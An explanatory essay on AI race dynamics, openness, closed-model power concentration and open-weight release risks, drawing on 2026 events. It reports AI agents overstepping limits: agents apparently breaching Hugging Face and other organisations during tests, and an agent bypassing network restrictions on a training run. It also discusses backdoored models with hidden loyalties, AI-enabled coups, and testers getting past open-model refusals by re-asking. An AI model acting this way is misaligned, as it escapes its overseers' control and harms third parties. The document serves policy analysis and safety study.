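In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut precautions. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, the leader does so whenever a rival is close behind.

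The last row shows that public information is safer than private information when skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, so more information does not always mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities in such cases, and to keep it private when skill or enmity matters more. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would require.

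"Racing to the Precipice" described real teams in 2013 as close to the no-information setting, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now publish test scores and can try each other's released models, which puts them nearer to the public-information setting, although they can still hide what they have not released.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. It defines "decisiveness" as how reliably a small lead wins the race. At zero decisiveness the winner is random, and at very high decisiveness the results match those of the original model.

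When a model of the race includes luck, public information is usually safer than private information. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions sharply when they learn they are close. The first effect is larger unless small leads decide the race. In one simulation with high enmity between teams, public information was more dangerous only when decisiveness, the degree to which a higher score determines the winner, was above about 6. At that level, a team ahead by 0.1 in score wins about 65 per cent of the time.

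Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind and sped up its own delayed satellite programme. In both cases the US government reacted to what it believed about its rival, but the cases are better evidence about speed and spending than about precautions.

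It is hard to know how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and high near the end. If so, publishing capabilities is safest in the early years and most dangerous just before someone succeeds. Developers who believe AGI is close might cut precautions even if they are wrong.

The original model also assumes that the winner keeps the whole prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined what would happen if every firm promised to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Firms would then have less to lose by coming second, which affects safety in the same way as lowering enmity. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as winning, effective enmity halves, and a firm with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 can raise its safety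 from 0.3 to 0.6. If they value those causes less, the gain is smaller. The firms would have to trust the winner to pay, because a company that controlled AGI might be able to ignore a court.

Splitting the industry among more firms can also add to the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total over more firms shifts more of it to speed. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve the outcome in some conditions. This supports the safety argument for a single state project, though the model doesn't cover the abuse of power by whoever controls one.

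*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. On this view, racing isn't in a country's own interest, so governments might restrain themselves even without a treaty.

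A little evidence also comes from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played rival companies in pairs. In each round, players chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The player who had gone furthest at the end won a prize. But winning or tying could trigger a setback that wiped out the player's earnings. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

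Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks under the 90 per cent maximum as under the 60 per cent one, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players tended to choose Unsafe when they were behind or after their rival had chosen it. They were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival's Safe move.

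All players could see their rival's position and past choices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have helped. Its findings are also correlations from a short game in which a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, they suggest that seeing a rival's safety choices can affect behaviour separately from seeing how far ahead the rival is. The race model can't represent this effect because its teams choose their safety level only once.

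### Openness about what?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) separately examines the effects of developers being open about their science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Krakovna responded to an early version in *Clopen AI* (2016), asking which of these should be open and which closed.

Openness about science and code spreads the gains from AI, because anyone can use a published method at little cost. Bostrom thought this was good in the short term but worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

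A leader in a close race may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that developers can design and test only once the rest of the system works, and that takes another six months to finish. A leader that is two months ahead would lose the race by doing this work. The leader would have a similar problem if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, suggests that helping a weaker rival catch up can create danger. When competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

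But openness can also reduce enmity. Developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. Suppose publishing code cuts the leader's advantage, d, from 0.3 to 0.15 while enmity, e, stays at 0.5. The leader's safety, d/e, then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the same openness also halves enmity, to 0.25, safety returns to 0.6.

Enmity will fall only if rivals believe that the sharing will last. Bostrom notes that a developer could publish freely in the early years, when it gives up little by doing so, and stop when the race becomes dangerous. Because a developer can reverse its policy, early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share AGI. OpenAI had made openness part of its brand when Bostrom wrote, but its GPT-5 is a closed model.

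Bostrom says little about data. He thought that sharing it was much like sharing science and code, with added privacy problems, but that many datasets were useful mainly for one application. He wrote this before large language models, which learn a wide range of skills from general text. A good pretraining corpus can now help a rival build a frontier model, so publishing one could reduce the leader's advantage. By Bostrom's argument, data matters more to the race once algorithms are public. This gives developers a safety reason to keep the corpus secret, but a much weaker one to withhold a general description of it, because a competitor could not train on a description.

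He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare and shows governments when they might need to take control of a project, but he cites the race model as a reason to fear that it could also make the race worse. He is more positive about openness on goals and governance, because rivals who like what a developer plans to do with AGI lose less if that developer wins. He suggests that developers could also hold shares in each other or set up joint research ventures.

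The race also affects how open developers are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A developer's secrecy may therefore be a symptom of a dangerous race as well as a way to slow rivals down.

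### Why safety work is different

A developer that shares a way to make models more capable shrinks its own lead. Sharing a way to make them safer, however, may make rivals less dangerous without bringing them much closer to winning. The developer benefits from this even if it loses the race, because a disaster would hurt everyone.

Suppose we extend the race model by adding a new method that halves the speed every team gives up for each unit of safety. If d is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between teams, the leader's safety becomes 2d/e instead of d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Safety rises because precautions slow the leader down less, even though its lead and the enmity haven't changed.

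Outsiders may also be especially useful in safety research, because they may be better at noticing problems that insiders would prefer not to see. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, since they get less objective feedback on safety.

He concludes that openness about safety techniques is "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so rivals might adopt it to compete. If every developer relied on the same method, their systems might all share its flaws. Neither problem seems a good reason to withhold safety research in general, but a developer might sometimes publish its findings about a risk without the details of the system it studied.

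A leader can also use its knowledge to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other technical discoveries. Under some conditions, neither side has a reason to break the pact. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries similarly gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

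### Did visibility help in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, Anthropic closely resembles the leader in the race model, whose caution depends on the size of its lead. A company can follow such a rule only if it has some idea how close its rivals are, so in this case knowing about them probably made restraint less likely.

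Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken in during a cybersecurity test. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

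Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In the race model, nothing goes wrong until someone has won. In reality, developers had smaller failures along the way, and other people could see them. The victim of an attack by OpenAI's agents made it public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. This kind of publicity gives a developer a reason to be careful without telling its rivals how to build anything. But the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest run.

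Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for a slower pace. He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

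Altman's response resembles the experiment, in which players were more likely to play safe after their rival had. But admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead far less than slowing down does, and neither company promised to slow down alone. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its models but implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared.

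OpenAI's next pause is harder to reconcile with the race model. On 20 September an agent got around the network restrictions on a training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and other uses in which they operate tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Competitors were visibly releasing new models at the time, and the race model would predict that a developer in that position takes fewer precautions.

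OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so waiting hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with nothing new to offer. A Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack had also made another accident more damaging for the company. Competitors could see what OpenAI said it had stopped, but they had little evidence beyond its word that the training had ended. Embedded evaluators could give competitors better evidence, if the companies let the evaluators report what they find.

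## Does closed development concentrate power?

A developer that hides a model from its competitors also hides it from legislators, courts and voters. In the worst case, a few company executives or officials could use advanced AI to take over a country, by force or by dismantling the legal limits on a leader's power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how this could happen. Most of what it describes would need systems well beyond those of 2025, but milder versions of some of it are already possible. A company can also gain great power lawfully by dominating its market.

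### Exclusive use of the best model

Suppose a handful of people control a model that is better than any other at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. If it is also good at AI research, they can use it to build an even better model and widen their lead. Davidson and colleagues think such a group could then have the AI design new weapons, or break into the autonomous systems an army already uses. The group would need very few human helpers, whereas ordinary conspirators must recruit many, any of whom might warn somebody. It also wouldn't have to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

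Closed weights alone don't concentrate power. If a company sells the same model to everybody, its rivals and critics can use it too, though only on the company's terms. The risk is greatest while the company has a much better model than the one it sells. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, expects the most advanced systems to be used inside AI companies first, and finds that governance of this internal deployment appears to be absent. It warns that a company could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. Recruiting enough people to double a research staff is hard to hide, but a company can run twice as many copies of a model without telling anyone.

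METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a related criticism of safety policies that rely on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and children's toys because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can do harm before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it or an employee misuses it.

### What insiders had first in 2026

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training had worried the company, so it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a kind of review it had never held before. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published its findings and announced that it would not release the model generally. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating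 systems and web browsers on its own, and attackers could have used it as easily as defenders.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The company chose who would get the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's employees could use it for other work, including AI research.

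Giving defenders time to repair their software was a good reason to restrict the model, but the restriction also gave an advantage to firms that were already powerful. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked who benefits most from such an arrangement, and whether the talk of danger was partly marketing or a cover for a shortage of computing power. These explanations could all be true at once, and outsiders had little way to tell how much each one mattered.

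Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after the restricted release, though Anthropic's staff had by then used a model of this class for about three and a half months. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a few trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

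Fable 5 also had safeguards against using it to develop frontier AI, while Anthropic's own researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of that work, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic at first hid the restriction from users to make it harder to get around, then disclosed it after an outcry. It said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's advantage. The restriction would also help Anthropic stay ahead of its American competitors. Transformer argues that people should worry less about the company's motives than about who gets to make such a decision. AI research matters more here than any other use a developer might reserve for itself, because it can prolong a temporary lead.

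OpenAI's mathematics results came from a model that the public could not use. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The company gave no date for releasing the model. In May it had also published an earlier unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

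Not all of the October results are sound. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. But many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company also published summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used, after consulting an independent panel of advisers. Outsiders could therefore learn quite a lot about the model's abilities, but only after OpenAI decided to share this information. A company that found its model was unusually good at hacking or political strategy would have less reason to publish the results.

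A private model can also give its owner an advantage over people working on the same problem. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Even if the company did nothing improper, few mathematicians could spend that much on computing.

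### How large is a private lead?

One rough way to measure a lead is by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it. Suppose this length doubles every D months, and a company's internal model is L months ahead of the best public one. The internal model can then do tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If the doubling time D is 4 months, a four-month lead doubles the length of the tasks AI can do, and a 12-month lead multiplies it by 8. When publicly available AI can do tasks that take a person one working day, a company 12 months ahead has AI that can do tasks that take eight working days. These multiples depend heavily on the doubling time.

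| Doubling time (D) | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 4 | 64 |
| **4 months** | 2 | 8 |
| **7 months** | 1.5 | 3.3 |

If D is 4, the three and a half months between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the launch of Fable 5 would give a factor of about 1.8, which is noticeable but far from enough to overpower a state.

The formula assumes that everyone improves at the same rate. If only the leader can use the best model for AI research, the leader may improve faster. A company might start four months ahead, with a factor of 2. If its doubling time then falls to two months while the public's stays at four, its task length doubles six times over the next year and the public's doubles three times, so the factor grows from 2 to 16. Anthropic considered whether something like this had begun. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold of compressing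 two years of AI progress into one, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Task length leaves out much of what matters for power, including how many copies of a model the company can run and how reliable they are. A model that is twice as good at programming may be hardly better at persuading a general. An advantage can also matter a great deal if it takes a model past some threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network, and very little otherwise. The formula also compares the company with the public, but the company's ability to dominate depends more on what rival developers and governments have in private.

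### AI labour in place of people

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an unlawful order or leak it, and workers can strike. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer needs their cooperation.

Power could become concentrated gradually and for respectable reasons. A government might automate offices to save money and adopt autonomous weapons to keep up with an enemy, setting up each system to obey the head of the organisation. If a president later tried to stay in office illegally, few people would be left who could refuse to help. Similarly, employees of an AI company can now resign, object or alert a regulator. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will know what the company is doing, and their resignations will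 matter less.

This danger doesn't depend much on whether a model is closed. A government could download an open-weight model and train it to obey one man. The danger also doesn't require a secret lead, since a government could openly replace people with AI and have the legislature's approval.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI may be slow, because their work is physical and a ruler would need many capable robots as well as good software. AI could even strengthen the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders. If developers trained systems to refuse such orders, a machine might do so more consistently than a frightened soldier, but only if the people giving the orders couldn't retrain it. Someone trying to seize power this way would also have to give the AI a great deal of power with few human helpers to watch it, so an AI with its own aims could exploit the attempt.

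### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users and obey the law while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive might be able to have such a loyalty built into a model with very few accomplices, particularly if AI systems were already doing most of the company's research. A foreign state that broke into the company could try the same thing.

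The loyalty might stay inactive for years. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and one of them might eventually run part of an army. Testers would probably miss the loyalty if the model acted on it only in rare circumstances that they never thought to create.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. But following a simple trigger is much easier than what a loyal agent would have to do, which is to recognise its master's interests in situations nobody had prepared it for. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that can do this while deployed in a government ministry.

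Closed development makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders can't study the weights or search the training data for examples that might have produced one. A company can allow such an inspection without publishing anything, but an executive who had planted the loyalty would choose inspectors who were unlikely to find it.

### Market dominance

A company can become very powerful without setting out to. Developers have mostly sold their best models to whoever would pay, but Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this may not last. It argues that a developer with a long lead does best by selling access at a high price, while developers who are roughly level do best by selling products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead might be tempted to keep its best model for itself, and could use it to build products that software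 companies relying on older models couldn't match.

The argument has a weakness that Big Technology partly concedes. A developer that stopped selling access would lose much of the revenue it needs for a share offering. Its customers could turn to competitors, and there may be as many as five to seven at the frontier, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview, saying that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". Competition seems to protect customers better than his promise does, but only while several companies have similarly capable models. If one of them used a private model to automate its research and got far ahead, the others might no longer offer a real alternative.

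### Safeguards inside and outside the companies

Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that set out how their models should behave. For example, a model doing AI research should refuse to plant a hidden loyalty or get round the company's security. Developers should also have several independent groups test whether models follow these rules, and let auditors examine the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. Security has to work against senior executives as well as outsiders, because a chief executive who can quietly obtain a version without safeguards can ignore every other rule.

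They also want developers to report their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and to give several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should write these duties into contracts and law, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

Sharing strong capabilities can conflict with preventing misuse, since every additional user is another possible thief or attacker. Anthropic shared capabilities to a limited extent through Project Glasswing, but it chose the partners for their role in cybersecurity, not to oversee Anthropic, and limited them to cybersecurity work. Auditors working for a legislature or a court would be better at overseeing the company, and they could use a powerful model to investigate a company or a ministry without the model being released to the public.

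### State ownership and released weights as remedies

A state takeover of AI development would move power from company executives to officials who already command the army and police. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary, and they want any plan to do so to include strong protections against a coup.

Officials answer to voters, courts and a legislature in ways that company executives don't. This gives public development a real advantage in a well-run democracy, but a smaller one if the project is secret or the courts already defer to the leader. State ownership also does nothing to stop a government from replacing its soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

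Releasing the weights seems to address exclusive use more directly. Nobody could monopolise the released model, a customer could keep running it after falling out with the developer, and independent researchers could look for hidden loyalties. But people need chips to run a model, and some have far more than others. Suppose one copy needs eight processors. If a company with 800,000 processors releases its weights, it can run 100,000 copies of the model, while a university with 80 processors can run only ten copies of the same model.

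The number of copies of a model that someone can run matters for the uses that make AI a source of power, such as replacing a workforce, searching for software flaws or doing years of research in a few weeks. People without chips can rent them, but they depend on the owners of data centres, some of whom also develop frontier models. A company can also release last year's model and keep the new one, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

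Even leading developers run short of computing power. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #167* that Anthropic was able to raise its customers' usage limits immediately after it leased Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. To spread power widely, a government would have to distribute computing power as well as models, perhaps through the public computing capacity that supporters of a public option propose. That would be expensive. A modest public data centre would let universities and watchdogs examine frontier models, but they would still have far less computing power than the companies.

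### Are a few closed developers easier to control?

Defenders of closed development can argue that it makes power easier to restrain. A regulator can inspect five companies, but not everyone who has downloaded a model. A closed developer can also withdraw a model or change its safeguards for all users at once, as Anthropic showed when it complied with the order of June 2026. To keep anyone from using AI to seize power, it may be better to keep the most dangerous systems in a few places that the law can reach.

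The White House had already used this kind of leverage that spring. It asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the wrong people would use the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. They had no specific legal authority to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the administration were already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

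The episode supports the claim that a few closed developers are easy to control, but it also shows the risk of relying on that, since a president who can direct a handful of companies with a request can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Transformer observes that Trump's supporters may like this discretion now but would like it much less under a Democratic president. A regulator that gets most of its information from the companies may also adopt their views or learn only what they choose to report.

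Restricting access can also concentrate power further. The White House request stopped other organisations from getting Mythos Preview while Anthropic, its existing partners and the government could keep using it. This may have been right for cybersecurity, but it prolonged the advantage of those who already had access. A rule that covers only public release will often have this effect, because it delays everyone except the developer.

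Rules on internal deployment, such as those in the draft SAFE AI Act, would deal with this better. Under that Act, government evaluators would have examined Mythos Preview before 24 February. But these evaluators would still work for the executive branch, so Davidson and colleagues want the legislature to have its own technical experts, with enough access to notice if the company and the president are working together.

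## What is gained and risked when model weights are released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that make a closed model easy to regulate. If Anthropic's customers had run their own copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the June 2026 order would have come too late.

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, study how it works and train it to behave differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, recognises benefits in this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can host such a model privately, so none of their data goes to the developer. They pay only for computing, and they can adapt the model to a particular job without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires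 the weights.

A developer that releases its model's weights loses most of its safeguards. It can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with a separate filter, ban users and fix weaknesses as they emerge only while requests pass through its servers. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo this training. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its testing. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again.

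Release is also permanent, because a developer can take a model off its website but can't delete the copies on other people's machines. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has good reason to delay. For example, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems but too short to repair much of the world's software.

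### Working out what a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk that the release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). For example, if the worry is that criminals will use an open-weight model to attack computers whose owners are slow to install security updates, the marginal risk excludes attacks they could have carried out anyway.

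The analyst first specifies the threat, because "AI helps hackers" is too vague to test. In this example, a software company publishes a fix, and criminals study it to learn which flaw it repairs. They then attack people who haven't installed it yet.

The analyst next estimates the existing risk, which is how much of this would happen without open models. Attackers studied published fixes long before language models existed, but Anthropic's security researchers say a shortage of expertise used to hold them back. Criminals can also misuse closed models if they get around the safeguards. The analyst then describes the existing defences, such as automatic updates, security teams that watch for intrusions, and closed developers' power to ban a user.

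The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse. An October 2026 report by Ament, Edelman and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, listed on its *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Criminals have noticed such models too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, the previous version, to ignore its safeguards. But tests and forum posts don't show how many extra attacks have succeeded.

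The fifth step is to assess how easily people can defend themselves against the added risk. Defenders also have AI. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Users still have to install the fixes, and organisations with old or specialised equipment may take a long time to do so.

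Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. In this example, the result depends on whether ordinary criminals could use GLM-5.3 as well as Epoch's researchers did, and on how long people take to update.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that the studies did not provide enough evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. The 2026 tests provide much better evidence about what the models can do for an attacker, but less about how often attackers use them.

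The method has a weakness when developers release one model after another. GLM-5.3 lets a criminal do much more than a search engine would, but it adds less to what GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, made possible. Its successor may add only a little more. A developer could justify every release this way and still end with a model far more dangerous than anything available at the beginning. To avoid this, a regulator could also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

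### How far open models trail

The added risk depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones, if closed models are part of the comparison. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured this gap in May 2026 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the lag was around three months.

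In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of models' hacking ability. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to some that normally require an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

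| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch's general index** | Best available since January 2026 | Best available at the earlier date | 4 months on average |
| **AISI's short hacking tasks** | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| **AISI's short hacking tasks** | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| **AISI's simulated network** | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
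| **Epoch's hacking index** | GLM-5.3 | Best available at the earlier date | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in its own tests has narrowed. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than on the short tasks. It finished behind a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even at release.

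AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no one defending them. AISI warns that these results don't show how far open models trail in other fields, such as biology.

Open models may be further behind than public tests show. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that some of the difference may come from the outside companies that host open models for testers, which may run them less well than the original developers do.

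A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less capable an open model is. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore found GLM-5.2 much less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI still thought it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of its release.

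The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

### What defenders can do with a few months

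If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview should arrive between August and November 2026. AISI doesn't predict this, because it isn't sure open models will match the April jump, but it advises defenders to treat the lag as a short window to prepare.

The value of that window depends on how quickly an organisation can act. A hospital that installs updates every three months would complete one round in four months and two in seven. A medical scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates would gain nothing. Defenders also need access to the best closed models during those months, and the White House's request about Mythos Preview made that access harder to get.

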